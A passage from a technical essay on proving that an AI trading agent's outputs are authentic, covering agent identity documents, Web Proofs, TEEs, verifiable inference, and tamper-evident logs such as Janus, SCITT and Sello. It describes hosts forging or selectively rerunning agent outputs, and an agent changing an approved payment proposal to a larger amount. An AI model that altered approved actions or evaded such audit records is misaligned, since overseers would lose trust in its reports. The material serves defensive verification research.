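$\widehat{\mathsf{Core}}$ and $\hat{t}$ describe the components, and $\hat{V}_{\mathsf{Core}}$ and $\hat{V}_t$ contain the data needed to check their proofs. Following the sample document in the paper, the trading agent's AID could include:

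```
core:
  model and version, web address of the model service
  hash of the code that builds requests
  hash of the code that parses replies
  version of the proof protocol, notary's public key
tools:
  price_feed:   web address, the same two hashes, verification data
  place_order:  web address, the same two hashes, verification data
```

The agent's identifier is a hash of this document, written out as a string:

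$$\mathrm{ID}_{\mathcal{A}} = \mathsf{Hash}(\mathsf{serialize}(\mathrm{AID})).$$

If Alice knows the identifier, the host cannot substitute a document that names another model, because finding one with the same hash is infeasible. The document must be written in a fixed format, since listing `place_order` before `price_feed` would otherwise give the same agent a second identifier. The hash calculation must also leave out the sample document's field for the agent's own hash.

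According to Corollary 5.8, anyone who has the AID can reconstruct the verifier. This holds only if they can use the AID to obtain everything the verifier has to run. The sample document identifies the code that builds requests and parses replies only by its hash, so anyone reconstructing the verifier must get that code elsewhere. If the code contains a confidential prompt, the operator may not want to release the code.

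A correct hash also does not make the AID trustworthy. A malicious host could write an AID that names the host's own key as the notary's, then sign false records. $\mathsf{Verify}$ would accept them because they satisfy the AID. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the component proof systems are sound, but Alice must check that assumption herself or obtain the AID from someone she trusts.

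The AID does not name an owner either, so Alice's and Carol's copies of the trading agent have the same identifier. A proof can show that an order came from this kind of agent without showing that it came from Alice's copy. Lin and colleagues make the owner part of the agent's identity. Their agent stores its owner's biometric data and checks who is operating it, and a public blockchain records which user owns the agent.

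### When a change makes a new agent

Because the identifier is a hash, replacing the model or adding a tool creates a new agent. Replacing the notary's key also creates a new agent, even though the agent's behavior doesn't change. Some of these changes should require the user's approval, while others are routine maintenance.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is doing at the moment. The model, the tools and their permissions determine which actions are possible. These components rarely change, and each change should require new approval. The conversation, memories and user preferences determine which of those actions the agent chooses, and they may change freely.

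Each of Zhou's agents has a certificate that names its model and lists its tools, with an identifier, a version, a code hash and permissions for each. As a quick test before granting access to a credential, the verifier hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the certified hash, called the skills manifest hash. If the trading agent acquires `withdraw` halfway through a run, the hashes differ and the agent loses access. The test works only if the host reports the current tools honestly, because a host can hide `withdraw` by submitting the old list.

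Zhou criticises the scheme of Lin and colleagues for using only the program as the agent's identity. A harness can load new tools from an outside server while its program stays the same, so the agent could gain the power to withdraw funds without changing its identity. A comparison of the AID with Zhou's certificate shows which changes each one registers:

| Change | Identifier from the AID | Zhou's certificate |
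|---|---|---|
| New model version | Changes | No longer valid |
| `withdraw` added | Changes | No longer valid |
| Wider permissions for `place_order` | Changes only if the AID lists permissions | No longer valid |
| New notary key | Changes | Not part of the certificate |
| Limit raised from 2,100 to 2,900 dollars | Changes only if the hashed code contains the limit | Still valid |
| New memory | Same | Still valid |
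| Provider alters a closed-source tool | Same if its description and address stay the same | Still valid if its public description stays the same |

The prompt is the hardest of these to place. Raising the limit leaves the agent's abilities unchanged, so under Zhou's rule it is the same agent, but for the user the change determines whether the agent buys at 2,300 dollars. An operator's instruction to ignore the user's limit also adds no tool. It makes sense to divide the prompt by author. The hashed description should cover the operator's fixed instructions, and the user can check her own request in the starting transcript.

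A hash of the operator's system prompt does not show whether the harness keeps sending that prompt to the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents whose harness stopped sending the system prompt after the first turn. The agents reverted to the model's default identity on the second turn, and even 15 turns of earlier conversation in the transcript did not preserve the assigned persona. A hash of the stored prompt would have stayed the same throughout. The AID therefore has to specify when the harness must include the prompt in a request, and the verifier has to check each request against that rule.

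Closed-source services cause a different problem, since their operators can change them without changing their names. Zhou acknowledges this and suggests running the declared model again on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. If a model passes $n$ independent tests, then with confidence $1 - \alpha$ it diverges from the declared one on at most a fraction

$$\epsilon \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

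of inputs. After 100 tests without a failure, the bound at 99 per cent confidence is 4.5 per cent. That may be too loose for a trading agent. A substituted model that misbehaves on only 1 per cent of inputs passes all 100 tests with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the agent will meet in use.

Frequent updates make any strict rule hard to apply. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. The paper suggests certificates that renew automatically and approve a range of tool versions. A harmful update within the approved range would then need no new decision from a person, although the paper's own definition requires explicit approval for any change in capabilities.

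Other researchers argue that an agent can remain the same agent when its model changes. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent's identity by its continuing history, memory and executable code, which may move to another model, harness or server with authorized approval. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a behavioural test in which an agent's identity has drifted if the old and new versions differ by more than repeated runs of the same version do. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) also measures identity over time, with metrics such as continuity and consistency.

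These ideas serve a different purpose from the AID. A user who has worked with an assistant for a year may reasonably regard it as the same one after a model upgrade, but a verifier needs the exact version because a proof about the old model gives no evidence about the new one. A system could serve both the user and the verifier by giving each version its own hash and having the owner sign a statement that the new version succeeds the old one.

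### A trace that could exist and a run that took place

Grigor and colleagues do not discuss the following difficulties, which arise when one applies their definitions literally to the trading agent.

Membership of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$ requires only that a valid trace exists, and a sampling model gives almost any text some probability. If the model orders 50 ETH once in a billion runs, a valid trace with that order exists, so the order counts as authentic even if the host made it up. A low top_p makes the language smaller, but a huge number of unwanted messages remain. If every string is possible, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$ equals $\Sigma^*$, and a verifier that accepts everything is both complete and sound because there are no false messages for a host to prove.

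The paper's footnote requiring an actual run would avoid this, but $\mathrm{ValidTrace}_{\mathcal{A}}$ cannot test for one, so the requirement has to enter the definition of soundness. One way is to imagine an experiment in which the model service and every tool keep a private log:

1. The host makes any polynomial number of calls, with any inputs it likes. The services record each exchange.
2. The host outputs a message $m$ and a proof $\pi$.
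3. The host wins if the verifier accepts, but the logs contain no sequence of exchanges that starts from a permitted transcript, follows the update rule and includes $m$.

Soundness now means that every polynomial-time host wins with at most negligible probability. The verifier that accepts everything doesn't meet this definition, because a host could win without making any calls. The composition argument still works if each component proof shows that an exchange took place, not just that it was possible. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which isolated hardware audits private data, and it gives a guarantee of this form. It uses the Tamarin Prover, a program for checking security protocols, to verify that an accepted verdict must have come from a real audit session.

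The words "permitted transcript" are essential because, without them, a host could tell the real model to repeat "buy 50 ETH" and then present a genuine run.

Another approach is to remove the randomness. *DiFR* (2025) checks a model's output by repeating the computation with shared random numbers. A given transcript then has essentially one correct output, provided the host cannot choose the numbers. Otherwise, the host can search for numbers that make the model write "buy".

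The definition of completeness has a smaller flaw. It covers every valid trace $\tau$ and every authentic message $m$, without requiring that $m$ occur in $\tau$. For example, suppose the agent buys 1 ETH in one valid trace, and the message "sell 1 BTC" occurs only in another. Definition 5.2 requires the verifier to accept a proof of the sale made from the trace of the purchase, but the verifier in the composition theorem rejects it because the message is not in that trace. The theorem's claim of completeness is therefore false as literally stated. Requiring $m$ to be an output or tool input of $\tau$ fixes the definition.

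The proof should also authenticate the tool's name and the step number along with the string sent to the tool. Suppose the agent sends "buy 50 ETH" to `simulate_order`, a tool that estimates the cost of a trade without making it. That string is now an authentic tool input, so if the exchange checks only whether the string is in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$, the host can submit it as a real order.

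### Running the agent until it says "buy"

Even with these repairs, a host can influence the result by running the agent repeatedly. Suppose that at today's price the trading agent says "buy" in 5 per cent of runs. The host wants a purchase, so it starts run after run, discards every refusal and submits the first "buy". The probability of getting at least one within 60 runs is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954.$$

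The order comes from the declared model, with the right prompt, a correct price and a consistent transcript. Every proof is genuine, and the order satisfies the stricter definition of soundness because the run really took place. An authenticated decision in VeriTrade took 5.8 seconds on average, so 60 in sequence would take less than six minutes. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not prevent this kind of selective disclosure.

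Fixing the random numbers would prevent simple reruns, provided nobody could predict or choose those numbers. A randomness beacon is a public service that supplies such numbers. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses one called drand, which publishes a value every three seconds. Nobody can predict a value before its scheduled time, anyone can check it afterwards, and each scheduled time can have only one valid value. Alice and the host could agree in advance that the 12:00 value will determine the model's random draws. Running the agent again on the same transcript would then produce the same answer, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

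*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses a beacon to counter a similar trick in proofs where the verifier checks only randomly chosen parts of a model's computation. If the prover's data determines those parts, a dishonest prover can keep changing the data until the verifier misses the false part. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the prover needs 1.019 attempts on average, so the first attempt nearly always works.

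A beacon helps only if the host cannot vary anything else. If the host adds a space to the prompt or fetches the price again a second later, the transcript changes and the model may give a different answer. The agreement must also fix the text, the time and the number of runs.

The host could also make discarded runs visible by registering each run in a public log before it starts, and the verifier could accept only proofs that contain a registration number. *Right to History* (2026) describes append-only logs of this kind, which already record websites' encryption certificates. Short proofs show that an entry is in the log and that the operator has not shown different users different histories. If the host registers 60 runs and discloses one, Alice can see that 59 are missing. The host may claim that they crashed, so she needs a rule, such as rejecting any result if more than two runs are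 missing.

### Old proofs, several agents and autonomy

A host can also replay an old proof, for example by presenting last week's decision to buy ETH at 2,050 dollars as today's, when ETH costs 2,300. To prevent this, Grigor and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic timestamps or a randomness beacon. If each request must contain the latest value from a beacon such as drand, the request cannot be older than that value, because nobody knew the value before it was published. Alice can then reject any proof whose value is more than a minute old.

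This limits the age of a proof but not the number of attempts, since a host can start 60 runs in parallel within that minute. It also does not prevent the host from submitting the same order twice in quick succession, so the exchange has to number each order and refuse any number it has already seen.

The scheme covers a single model that calls tools one after another, and Grigor and colleagues leave parallel and hierarchical agents as an open problem. Parallel calls need a rule for ordering results in the transcript, or an honest run may fail the consistency check. For multiple agents, Zhou proves that if one agent in a chain produces unverifiable output, no later output can be traced to a legitimate computation from the start of the chain. If an unverified analyst agent reports to the trading agent that ETH is cheap, proofs about the trading agent show only that it processed this advice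 correctly.

For these reasons, Grigor and colleagues claim to provide authentication but not what they call host-independent autonomy. Such autonomy requires that a verifier can authenticate every output she sees, and that the host cannot "significantly influence" the agent's decisions by covert means such as suppression, timing or side channels. They regard authentication as a first step towards it.

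The paper does not specify what counts as a significant influence. One could measure influence with the total variation distance used for noninterference, taken between what the user sees with an honest host and with a malicious one. In the example of repeated runs, the host raises the probability of a purchase from 5 to about 95 per cent, a distance of about 0.90. A definition of autonomy could require this distance to be below a small limit $\delta$ for every host strategy.

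Such a definition must also specify when an honest host runs the agent. Suppose ETH moves between 2,080 and 2,120 dollars during the day, and Alice's limit is 2,100. A host that wants the agent to buy can wait until the price is 2,080 and then run it once, with fresh evidence and without discarding anything. Whether this is interference depends on whether Alice asked for a check at noon, every minute, or whenever the host chose.

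## Evidence for each step: methods, costs and who keeps the record

The composition theorem assumes that someone can prove each model call and tool call. The host could save every reply and show the user the copies, but these wouldn't prove what the service sent. Web services protect their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), in which the two ends agree on secret keys at the start of a session. The server signs part of this opening exchange, but only the shared keys protect what follows. Since the host has those keys too, it can change "2300" to "1900" and present a record that looks exactly like one from the price service.

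### Web Proofs

A Web Proof prevents this by splitting the keys between the host and a third party, the notary. Grigor and colleagues use an existing system of this kind, TLSNotary. For the trading agent's price check, it works as follows:

1. The host connects to the price service with the notary's help. They use multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their secret inputs. Neither can complete the session alone.
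2. The service receives an ordinary encrypted request and replies as it would to any client. Only the host can read the reply. The notary learns neither its contents nor which server sent it.
3. When the session ends, the notary signs a short commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The host shows the verifier the parts of the exchange she needs and hides others, such as its password for the service.
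5. The verifier checks these parts against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

The verifier then has to connect the web traffic with the trace. For each service, the agent's identity document specifies two deterministic functions. $\mathsf{Inject}$ turns a tool input such as "ETH" into a web request, and $\mathsf{Parse}$ turns the reply into a result such as "2300". She confirms that $\mathsf{Inject}$ maps the recorded input to the notarised request and that $\mathsf{Parse}$ maps the notarised reply to the recorded result. Model calls work the same way, except that $\mathsf{Inject}$ receives the whole transcript and $\mathsf{Parse}$ returns the output text and the requested tool calls.

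Unlike hiding a password, hiding part of the prompt does harm, because the verifier has to compare the request with the transcript she has rebuilt. A hidden passage might contain an instruction to buy at any price. Grigor and colleagues mention that recursive proofs could hide whole segments of a trace while still showing that the trace is consistent, but they do not develop the idea.

The user must also trust the notary, because a notary that colluded with the host could help it forge any reply. The notary can be a public service, several independent organisations that each hold a share of the key, or a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

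### A proxy in isolated hardware

A TEE can also replace the notary. A proxy running in the TEE connects to the price service, relays messages, and signs a record of them. The hardware attests which program is running, so the verifier can check that the program only relays and records messages. This is faster than a Web Proof because it needs no multi-party computation.

A proxy running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) handles all the traffic in readable form, including passwords and confidential prompts. Researchers have extracted secrets from TEE hardware through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a chip is doing, such as its timing. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend TEE proxies for public data such as prices. An attacker gains little by reading the price of ETH, but one who extracted the hardware's signing key could forge prices.

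### What a genuine reply proves

A flawless Web Proof of an exchange with Anthropic's server shows the verifier which bytes the server sent, but not which model computed them. This is true even if the request asks for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the reply names that model.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, calls these two properties data integrity and computational integrity. Data integrity means that a program obtained its data from the named source. Computational integrity means that an output came from running the named program on the given input. A proof that a weather report came from a particular website establishes data integrity, but the report may still be inaccurate.

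For the price feed, one can usually prove only the source, because no computation on the host's side would reveal the correct price of ETH. For the model, the difference matters, because a provider could serve a compressed version of the advertised model to save money, or substitute one without its safety training. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. Grigor and colleagues exclude such substitutions by assuming that outside services behave as specified, so their scheme protects the user from the host but not from the provider.

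In their tests, Grigor and colleagues reached OpenAI's GPT-4o through another company, RedPill. A Web Proof of that call shows that RedPill's server replied, so the user has to trust RedPill to have used GPT-4o.

### Proving which model ran

The most practical way to prove the computation is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash together with the output, which produces an attestation. If the program fixes the model's weights, the attestation ties the output to that model. Recent graphics processors support this kind of isolation for large language models, and Grigor and colleagues estimate that a call takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as an unprotected one. The user has to trust the manufacturer and the isolation. A host that rents access to a model cannot add this evidence itself, because the provider has to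 run the hardware and publish the attestations. The attestation does not show that the input is true. If the host gives the model an ETH price of 1,900 dollars, the attestation for the resulting decision is valid even if that price is wrong.

Succinct cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust hardware. In the usual pattern, the prover publishes a commitment $\mathrm{Com}(\theta)$ to the model's weights $\theta$, a commitment $\mathrm{Com}(x)$ to the input $x$, the output $y$ and a proof $\pi$ that

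$$y = f_\theta(x).$$

Checking $\pi$ takes far less computation than rerunning the model, and both the weights and the input can stay secret. The verifier still has to know that $\mathrm{Com}(\theta)$ belongs to the advertised model.

Producing the proof is the difficult part. Grigor and colleagues put the overhead at 100 to 10,000 times the computation itself, and wrote that such systems could handle only small and medium-sized networks, up to about the size of GPT-2. Their comparison lists 15 seconds "per token" for LeNet-5, a 61,000-parameter network. LeNet-5 classifies images and produces no tokens, so this figure is a poor basis for predicting how long proofs would take for a language model.

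The size limit is now out of date, but proofs are still slow. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues described zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve, three systems that prove an entire run of a transformer language model. They consider these systems early-stage infrastructure and not a replacement for ordinary model serving, especially with long inputs. They write that real-time verifiable inference would require proofs that are orders of magnitude faster.

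Most of these systems also round the model's decimal numbers, because the proofs work with whole numbers. The proven output can therefore differ from the original model's. If the trading agent is nearly undecided, rounding could turn "buy" into "wait". The rounded model should count as the agent's declared model, since the proof covers that model.

Proofs are more practical when a small model makes an important decision. Allen and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an agent uses a small model to decide whether to authorise a payment. The Jolt Atlas system generates a proof of the computation, and the agent records a hash of the proof on a blockchain.

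Another approach is to repeat the computation. A committee can run the model $N$ times and accept the majority's answer, which takes $N$ times the computation. Optimistic schemes avoid this by accepting one party's answer unless somebody disputes it before a deadline. The parties put down deposits, and whoever is wrong loses money. Each party keeps a commitment to its memory after every step. In a dispute, an arbiter compares the commitments from halfway through the computation. If they match, the error is in the later half; otherwise it is in the earlier half. Repeating this within the remaining half finds the disputed step among a trillion in about 40 rounds, and the arbiter executes only that step.

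This works only if someone is checking and the user can wait for the deadline, which a trader often can't. Honest parties must also get the same answer, but two honest runs of a language model can differ slightly even with the same random numbers, because graphics processors add numbers in different orders and rounding makes the order matter. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. Allen and colleagues describe two remedies. Verde forces every machine to use the same order, and TAO accepts differences within limits measured for each operation.

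Statistical proofs, which *Seal, Then Sample* strengthens with a beacon, require much less computation, adding only milliseconds for the prover. The prover commits to every intermediate value in the network. The verifier then picks an output neuron at random, follows a path back to the input and checks the arithmetic on that path. This detects a provider that runs a model sufficiently different from the advertised one, which covers many attempts to save money with a cheaper model. A provider that invents its intermediate values might still pass the check, and Allen and colleagues describe protection against this as an open problem.

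The following table compares the methods. The statistical figure comes from the survey, and the other times are rough estimates by Grigor and colleagues.

| Method | What it proves | What the user must trust | Time compared with a plain call |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE proxy | A server sent this reply | Hardware, proxy program, server | About 1× |
| Web Proof | A server sent this reply | Notary, server | 2–5× |
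| Local TEE | This program produced the output | Hardware and its manufacturer | 1–1.3× |
| Succinct cryptographic proof | The committed model produced the output | Cryptographic assumptions | 100–10,000× |
| Committee | Most members got this output | An honest majority | $N$ full runs |
| Optimistic re-execution | Nobody successfully disputed the output | An honest challenger and arbiter | About 1× without a dispute |
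| Statistical proof | The output did not come from a clearly different model | A prover that does not invent intermediate values | Milliseconds extra |

### What notarisation costs

Grigor and colleagues measured Web Proofs on Google Cloud machines with four virtual processors. Every request added 500 bytes and every reply added 1 KB. The notary for their main tests was about 5 milliseconds away, and a more distant one would probably be slower.

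Their simplest design sent all the messages of a session through one notarised connection. Setting it up for six messages took 9.8 seconds, and it could not handle more than six. They then opened a new connection for each message while the model was still answering the previous one. This cut the initial setup to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 rounds. The average times in seconds were:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarised, round 1 | Notarised, round 32 | Round 32 compared with direct |
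|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 | 3.35× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 | 3.67× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 | 1.93× |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 | 7.89× |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 | 6.70× |

According to the paper's abstract, the overhead is "typically under 3×". Every model's first call is below 3×, but by round 32 only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still is. Averaged over a session, Claude Haiku 4.5 is below 3×. Its 32 notarised rounds took 136.1 seconds, 2.4 times the 57.6 seconds that 32 direct calls would take at the measured speed. Mistral 3B's average is probably above 3×. If its time per call grew steadily from round to round, its average notarised call took about 3.6 seconds, nearly five times as long as a direct one.

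The ratios vary mostly because some models are faster than others, and the same delay is a larger proportion of a fast model's reply time. At round 32, notarisation added 4.3 to 5.2 seconds for all five models, because the time it takes depends on the transcript's length, not the model's size. The ratios also somewhat overstate the slowdown, because they compare a notarised call with a long transcript to a direct call with a short one, and a direct call would also slow down as the transcript grew.

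The paper gives two times for a single notarised call to Mistral 8B, 1.59 and 2.93 seconds. One table labels the higher figure "naïve", so it may come from the simpler design.

Length could be a bigger obstacle than time. Each request repeats the whole conversation, so by round 32 it is about 47 KB. Grigor and colleagues configured their own notaries to accept 64 KB, but the public notary they tested accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data per session. A request would exceed that limit by round 4, when it would be 5 KB. A coding agent with a transcript of 150,000 tokens would need to send about 600 KB, at around four characters per token. Regular summaries would keep the requests shorter.

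Running the notary in a TEE raised the total time for 32 rounds by 12 per cent, from 136.1 to 152.0 seconds. The TEE makes the notary harder to tamper with, and the notary still cannot read the messages.

In VeriTrade, Grigor and colleagues used a TEE proxy for prices and market sentiment, since neither is secret. For the model's decisions, they compared the proxy with Web Proofs over 20 runs of each. A decision averaged 4.20 seconds with the proxy and 5.80 seconds with Web Proofs, with standard deviations of about 0.7 seconds. They chose Web Proofs because the model calls contain a password and may contain confidential prompts, and because the extra 1.6 seconds is acceptable for an agent that trades only periodically.

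### Records that the operator keeps

Proofs about individual steps do not show that a trace is complete. If the agent orders 50 ETH and the host leaves that run out of its report, every proof in the report can still be valid. Whether the user finds out depends on who wrote the record and who kept it.

Few researchers on agent traces have addressed tampering. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found few reports of traces protected against tampering. Their selection method may partly explain this result. They followed citations from 15 works on subjects such as fact-checking, tool safety, memory and debugging, none of which is mainly about tamper-evident logs. They also warn that the absence of a kind of work from their survey does not mean that none exists.

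One system that does protect its log is Janus, which Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, designed for companies that must justify their agents' actions to a regulator. To avoid the gap that a crash can leave in an ordinary log, Janus records the decision before the action:

1. The agent proposes an action, and Janus records the proposal.
2. A set of rules decides whether to allow it, using only facts in the log. If a person or another program has to approve the action, Janus records the answer too.
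3. Janus stores the decision permanently.
4. Only then does the order go to the exchange.

Each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so an auditor with the company's public key can detect the change. The auditor can also recompute every decision without running the model again.

Arslan killed the program at every point in a set of test scenarios, 225 times in all, and each run resumed and reached the correct outcome. Checking a log of 100 million events took 254.5 seconds on a laptop. Recording and deciding on an action took a median of 5.39 milliseconds with one task at a time, but 65.90 milliseconds with 256 at once, which is over the 25-millisecond target. In a separate test, the system switched to a backup copy of the log after a crash and lost one acknowledged entry in 40. If that entry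 had permitted an order, the surviving log would not show why the order was sent.

Arslan also tested Janus with a real model that processed 50 invented loan applications. When the prompt omitted the limit of 5,000 euros, the model approved six loans above it. An agent without Janus paid all six, and the one with Janus paid none. An ordinary program that checked the amount stopped the payments, and he acknowledges that the same check would have worked without Janus. The log adds a record of why each payment failed, but it can also faithfully record a mistake. In a variant where a script approved everything, Janus paid four loans for which the model had reported a smaller amount than the application requested.

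While designing this experiment, Arslan found a serious flaw in Janus. A person could approve a payment of 100, and the agent could change the proposal to 1,000,000 while the decision was still pending. Janus then applied the approval to the larger amount. Each entry was correct by itself, so an audit that checked each decision separately found nothing wrong. Janus now ties each approval to the exact proposal.

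Janus protects the log from outsiders and from the agent, but much less from the company that runs it. Whoever holds the signing key can write a different history with new hashes and signatures, and an auditor who has never seen the original cannot detect the change. The company could also send an order without using Janus. Arslan plans to give copies of the latest hash to outside parties but has not built this, and nobody else has deployed the system.

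### A custodian for the log

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, assigns the log to an independent custodian. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture for publishing signed statements so that nobody can show different readers different histories. Like the conversation-record format, the proposal is a draft, dated April 2026 and due to expire on 15 October.

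The operator signs a record of each important action, such as a payment, a trade or access to regulated data. The record's place in the chain depends on the value

$$c_k = \mathsf{Hash}(d_k \,\|\, c_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, a),$$

where $d_k$ is a hash of record $k$, $s_k$ the stated time of the action and $a$ the agent's name. The symbol $\|$ joins strings end to end. The custodian checks that $c_{k-1}$ matches the previous record and that the record's number is one higher, then issues a signed receipt. If the operator later rewrites record 5, the new version conflicts with the custodian's copy and with any receipt that someone else has kept.

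The draft is only partly right that a gap in the numbering can reveal suppressed evidence even if an attacker controls the program that captures the actions. Removing record 5 after numbering leaves a gap, but an operator that never creates a record for the 50 ETH order can give number 5 to the next action. The custodian then receives an unbroken sequence with an action missing.

The stated times are also weak evidence. The operator must state a capture time within 300 seconds of submitting the record, but the stated time of the action can be any time before the capture. An operator could therefore backdate an order to an hour when ETH was cheaper. The draft assumes that the custodian is honest and independent, and Emirdag acknowledges that a custodian and an operator acting together could fabricate or suppress anything.

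The records cannot replace a full trace either, because they need only contain hashes of the agent's input and output, not the text.

### Receipts from the service that received the call

The exchange knows about the order for 50 ETH even if the operator never records it. In Sello, a protocol that Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes, each service that an agent calls signs a receipt:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The issuer of the token has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
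2. The exchange handles the order and writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs the result and publishes it in a public log that only allows additions.
4. The owner searches the log for receipts that belong to her token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

If the host now shows Alice a trace without the order for 50 ETH, she can use the receipt to detect the omission. The receipt contains only a hash of the order, but because the order is so short, Alice may be able to recover it by hashing likely orders until one matches.

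Receipts might also expose a host that reruns the agent until it outputs "buy". If the company that serves the model issued the receipts, 60 runs with Alice's token would leave 60 receipts. The host could do trial runs with someone else's token, but if each run used fresh random draws, getting "buy" in a trial would not guarantee the same answer in the run with Alice's token.

The cryptography adds little computing time. On a laptop with an Apple M2 processor, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. A signed receipt is 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. These times exclude network delays, because Figuera used a stand-in for the public log on the same machine. A service could publish its receipts in the background so that the agent wouldn't have to wait for the log.

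The log's clock limits the damage when someone steals a service's signing key. The thief can put any date on a false receipt but cannot choose when the log adds it. Sello therefore rejects any receipt that the log added after the service revoked the key, regardless of the date on the receipt. It still accepts false receipts that the log added between the theft and the revocation.

Sello cannot reveal actions that never reach a participating service. If the agent deletes files on the host's machine, no outside party can sign a receipt. A service that colludes with the operator can also withhold receipts or sign false ones. Even when services are honest, the log's operator could return only ten of twenty receipts to the owner, and each of the ten would pass every check. To prevent this, the owner can download the whole log, services can publish to several logs, or the log's operator can sign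 a statement that the answer is complete, but the first version of Sello requires none of these.

The records differ in what would reveal that the agent had ordered 50 ETH:

| Record | Who writes it | Who keeps it | What could reveal the missing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace with Web Proofs | Host | Host | Nothing, if the host leaves out the whole run |
| Janus | Operator | Operator | An earlier copy of the log, if the operator recorded the order and later removed it |
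| SCITT profile | Operator | Independent custodian | The custodian's copy, if the operator ever submitted the record |
| Sello | The exchange | Public log | The exchange's receipt, if the log returns it |

Sello gives the best chance of finding the order but depends most on other companies' cooperation, because every exchange, price service and model provider has to choose to issue receipts. A host can make Web Proofs of its calls to any service that uses TLS, without the service changing anything. Figuera says that no service had adopted Sello by 2026 and that none has a reason to. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, or that payment systems for agents could pay only services that issue them.

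## Does a security proof need a formal definition of the agent?

The proofs about monitors, interpreters and authenticated outputs all start from definitions, and several of those definitions needed repairs before the theorem meant what it seemed to mean. Someone who builds agents might reasonably ask whether all this work is necessary. The argument that it is runs as follows:

1. A proof establishes a statement about a precisely defined object.
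2. The descriptions that developers work with do not settle what an agent reads, what counts as its output, or which behaviour its user permits.
3. Nobody can therefore prove that an agent is secure until somebody settles these points.

Suppose the user tells the trading agent to pay no more than 2,100 dollars for 1 ETH. The agent buys at 2,095 dollars, and the exchange adds a 10-dollar fee, bringing the total to 2,105 dollars. Two people could agree on every event in this run and still disagree about whether the agent broke the limit. No proof could settle the question, because they disagree about whether the limit includes fees. Grigor and colleagues offer their pair as a remedy for loose industry descriptions, but it doesn't specify how a run starts or what happens when the model requests an unauthorised tool.

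The conclusion is only about proof, and an agent that nobody has formally defined may still withstand every attack. The argument also doesn't require a definition of the whole agent. The defined object could be smaller, such as a monitor between the agent and the exchange.

### The comparison with cryptography

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) supports the argument with the history of cryptography. Early cipher designers argued informally that their algorithms were secure, and people believed them until someone found an attack. Modern cryptographers instead define a scheme by its algorithms, a requirement for honest use and a requirement for use under attack. They usually state the last requirement as a game in which an adversary with specified powers tries to achieve a specified result, such as telling which of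 two messages was encrypted. A proof then shows that winning the game would mean solving a hard mathematical problem.

A formal definition can still be wrong. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, gives two examples from encryption. One definition required only that an attacker be unable to find the secret key, so a scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unchanged satisfies it. Another required that an attacker be unable to recover the message, so a scheme that encrypts only the second half of each message satisfies it. According to Goldreich, people built schemes that provably met such definitions, and attackers later broke them.

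Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, recalls an even emptier definition, a formula that a colleague believed captured the absence of leaks in his operating system. Lipton proved that every function satisfies the formula, so it held no information about that system. The authentication scheme of Grigor and colleagues has a similar weakness if the model gives every string some probability, because a verifier that accepts everything then counts as sound.

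### Critics of provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, argue in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) that theorems and proofs in the style of pure mathematics often have limited relevance to the security of real schemes, and that they lead to confusing and misleading papers. The *Journal of Cryptology* published the article as a position paper, and the journal's *Editor's Note* (2007) reports that some researchers thought it did not belong there.

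In a later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), Koblitz and Menezes divide provable security into a description of the protocol, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself, and collect cases in which each of these failed. A failure in the description affected Bluetooth, the standard for short-range wireless connections. When two devices pair, the process works roughly like this:

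1. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, which has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$.
2. Each device combines the point it received with a secret number of its own to compute a shared key.
3. Both devices compute a six-digit code from the exchange and display it. The owner confirms that the codes match.

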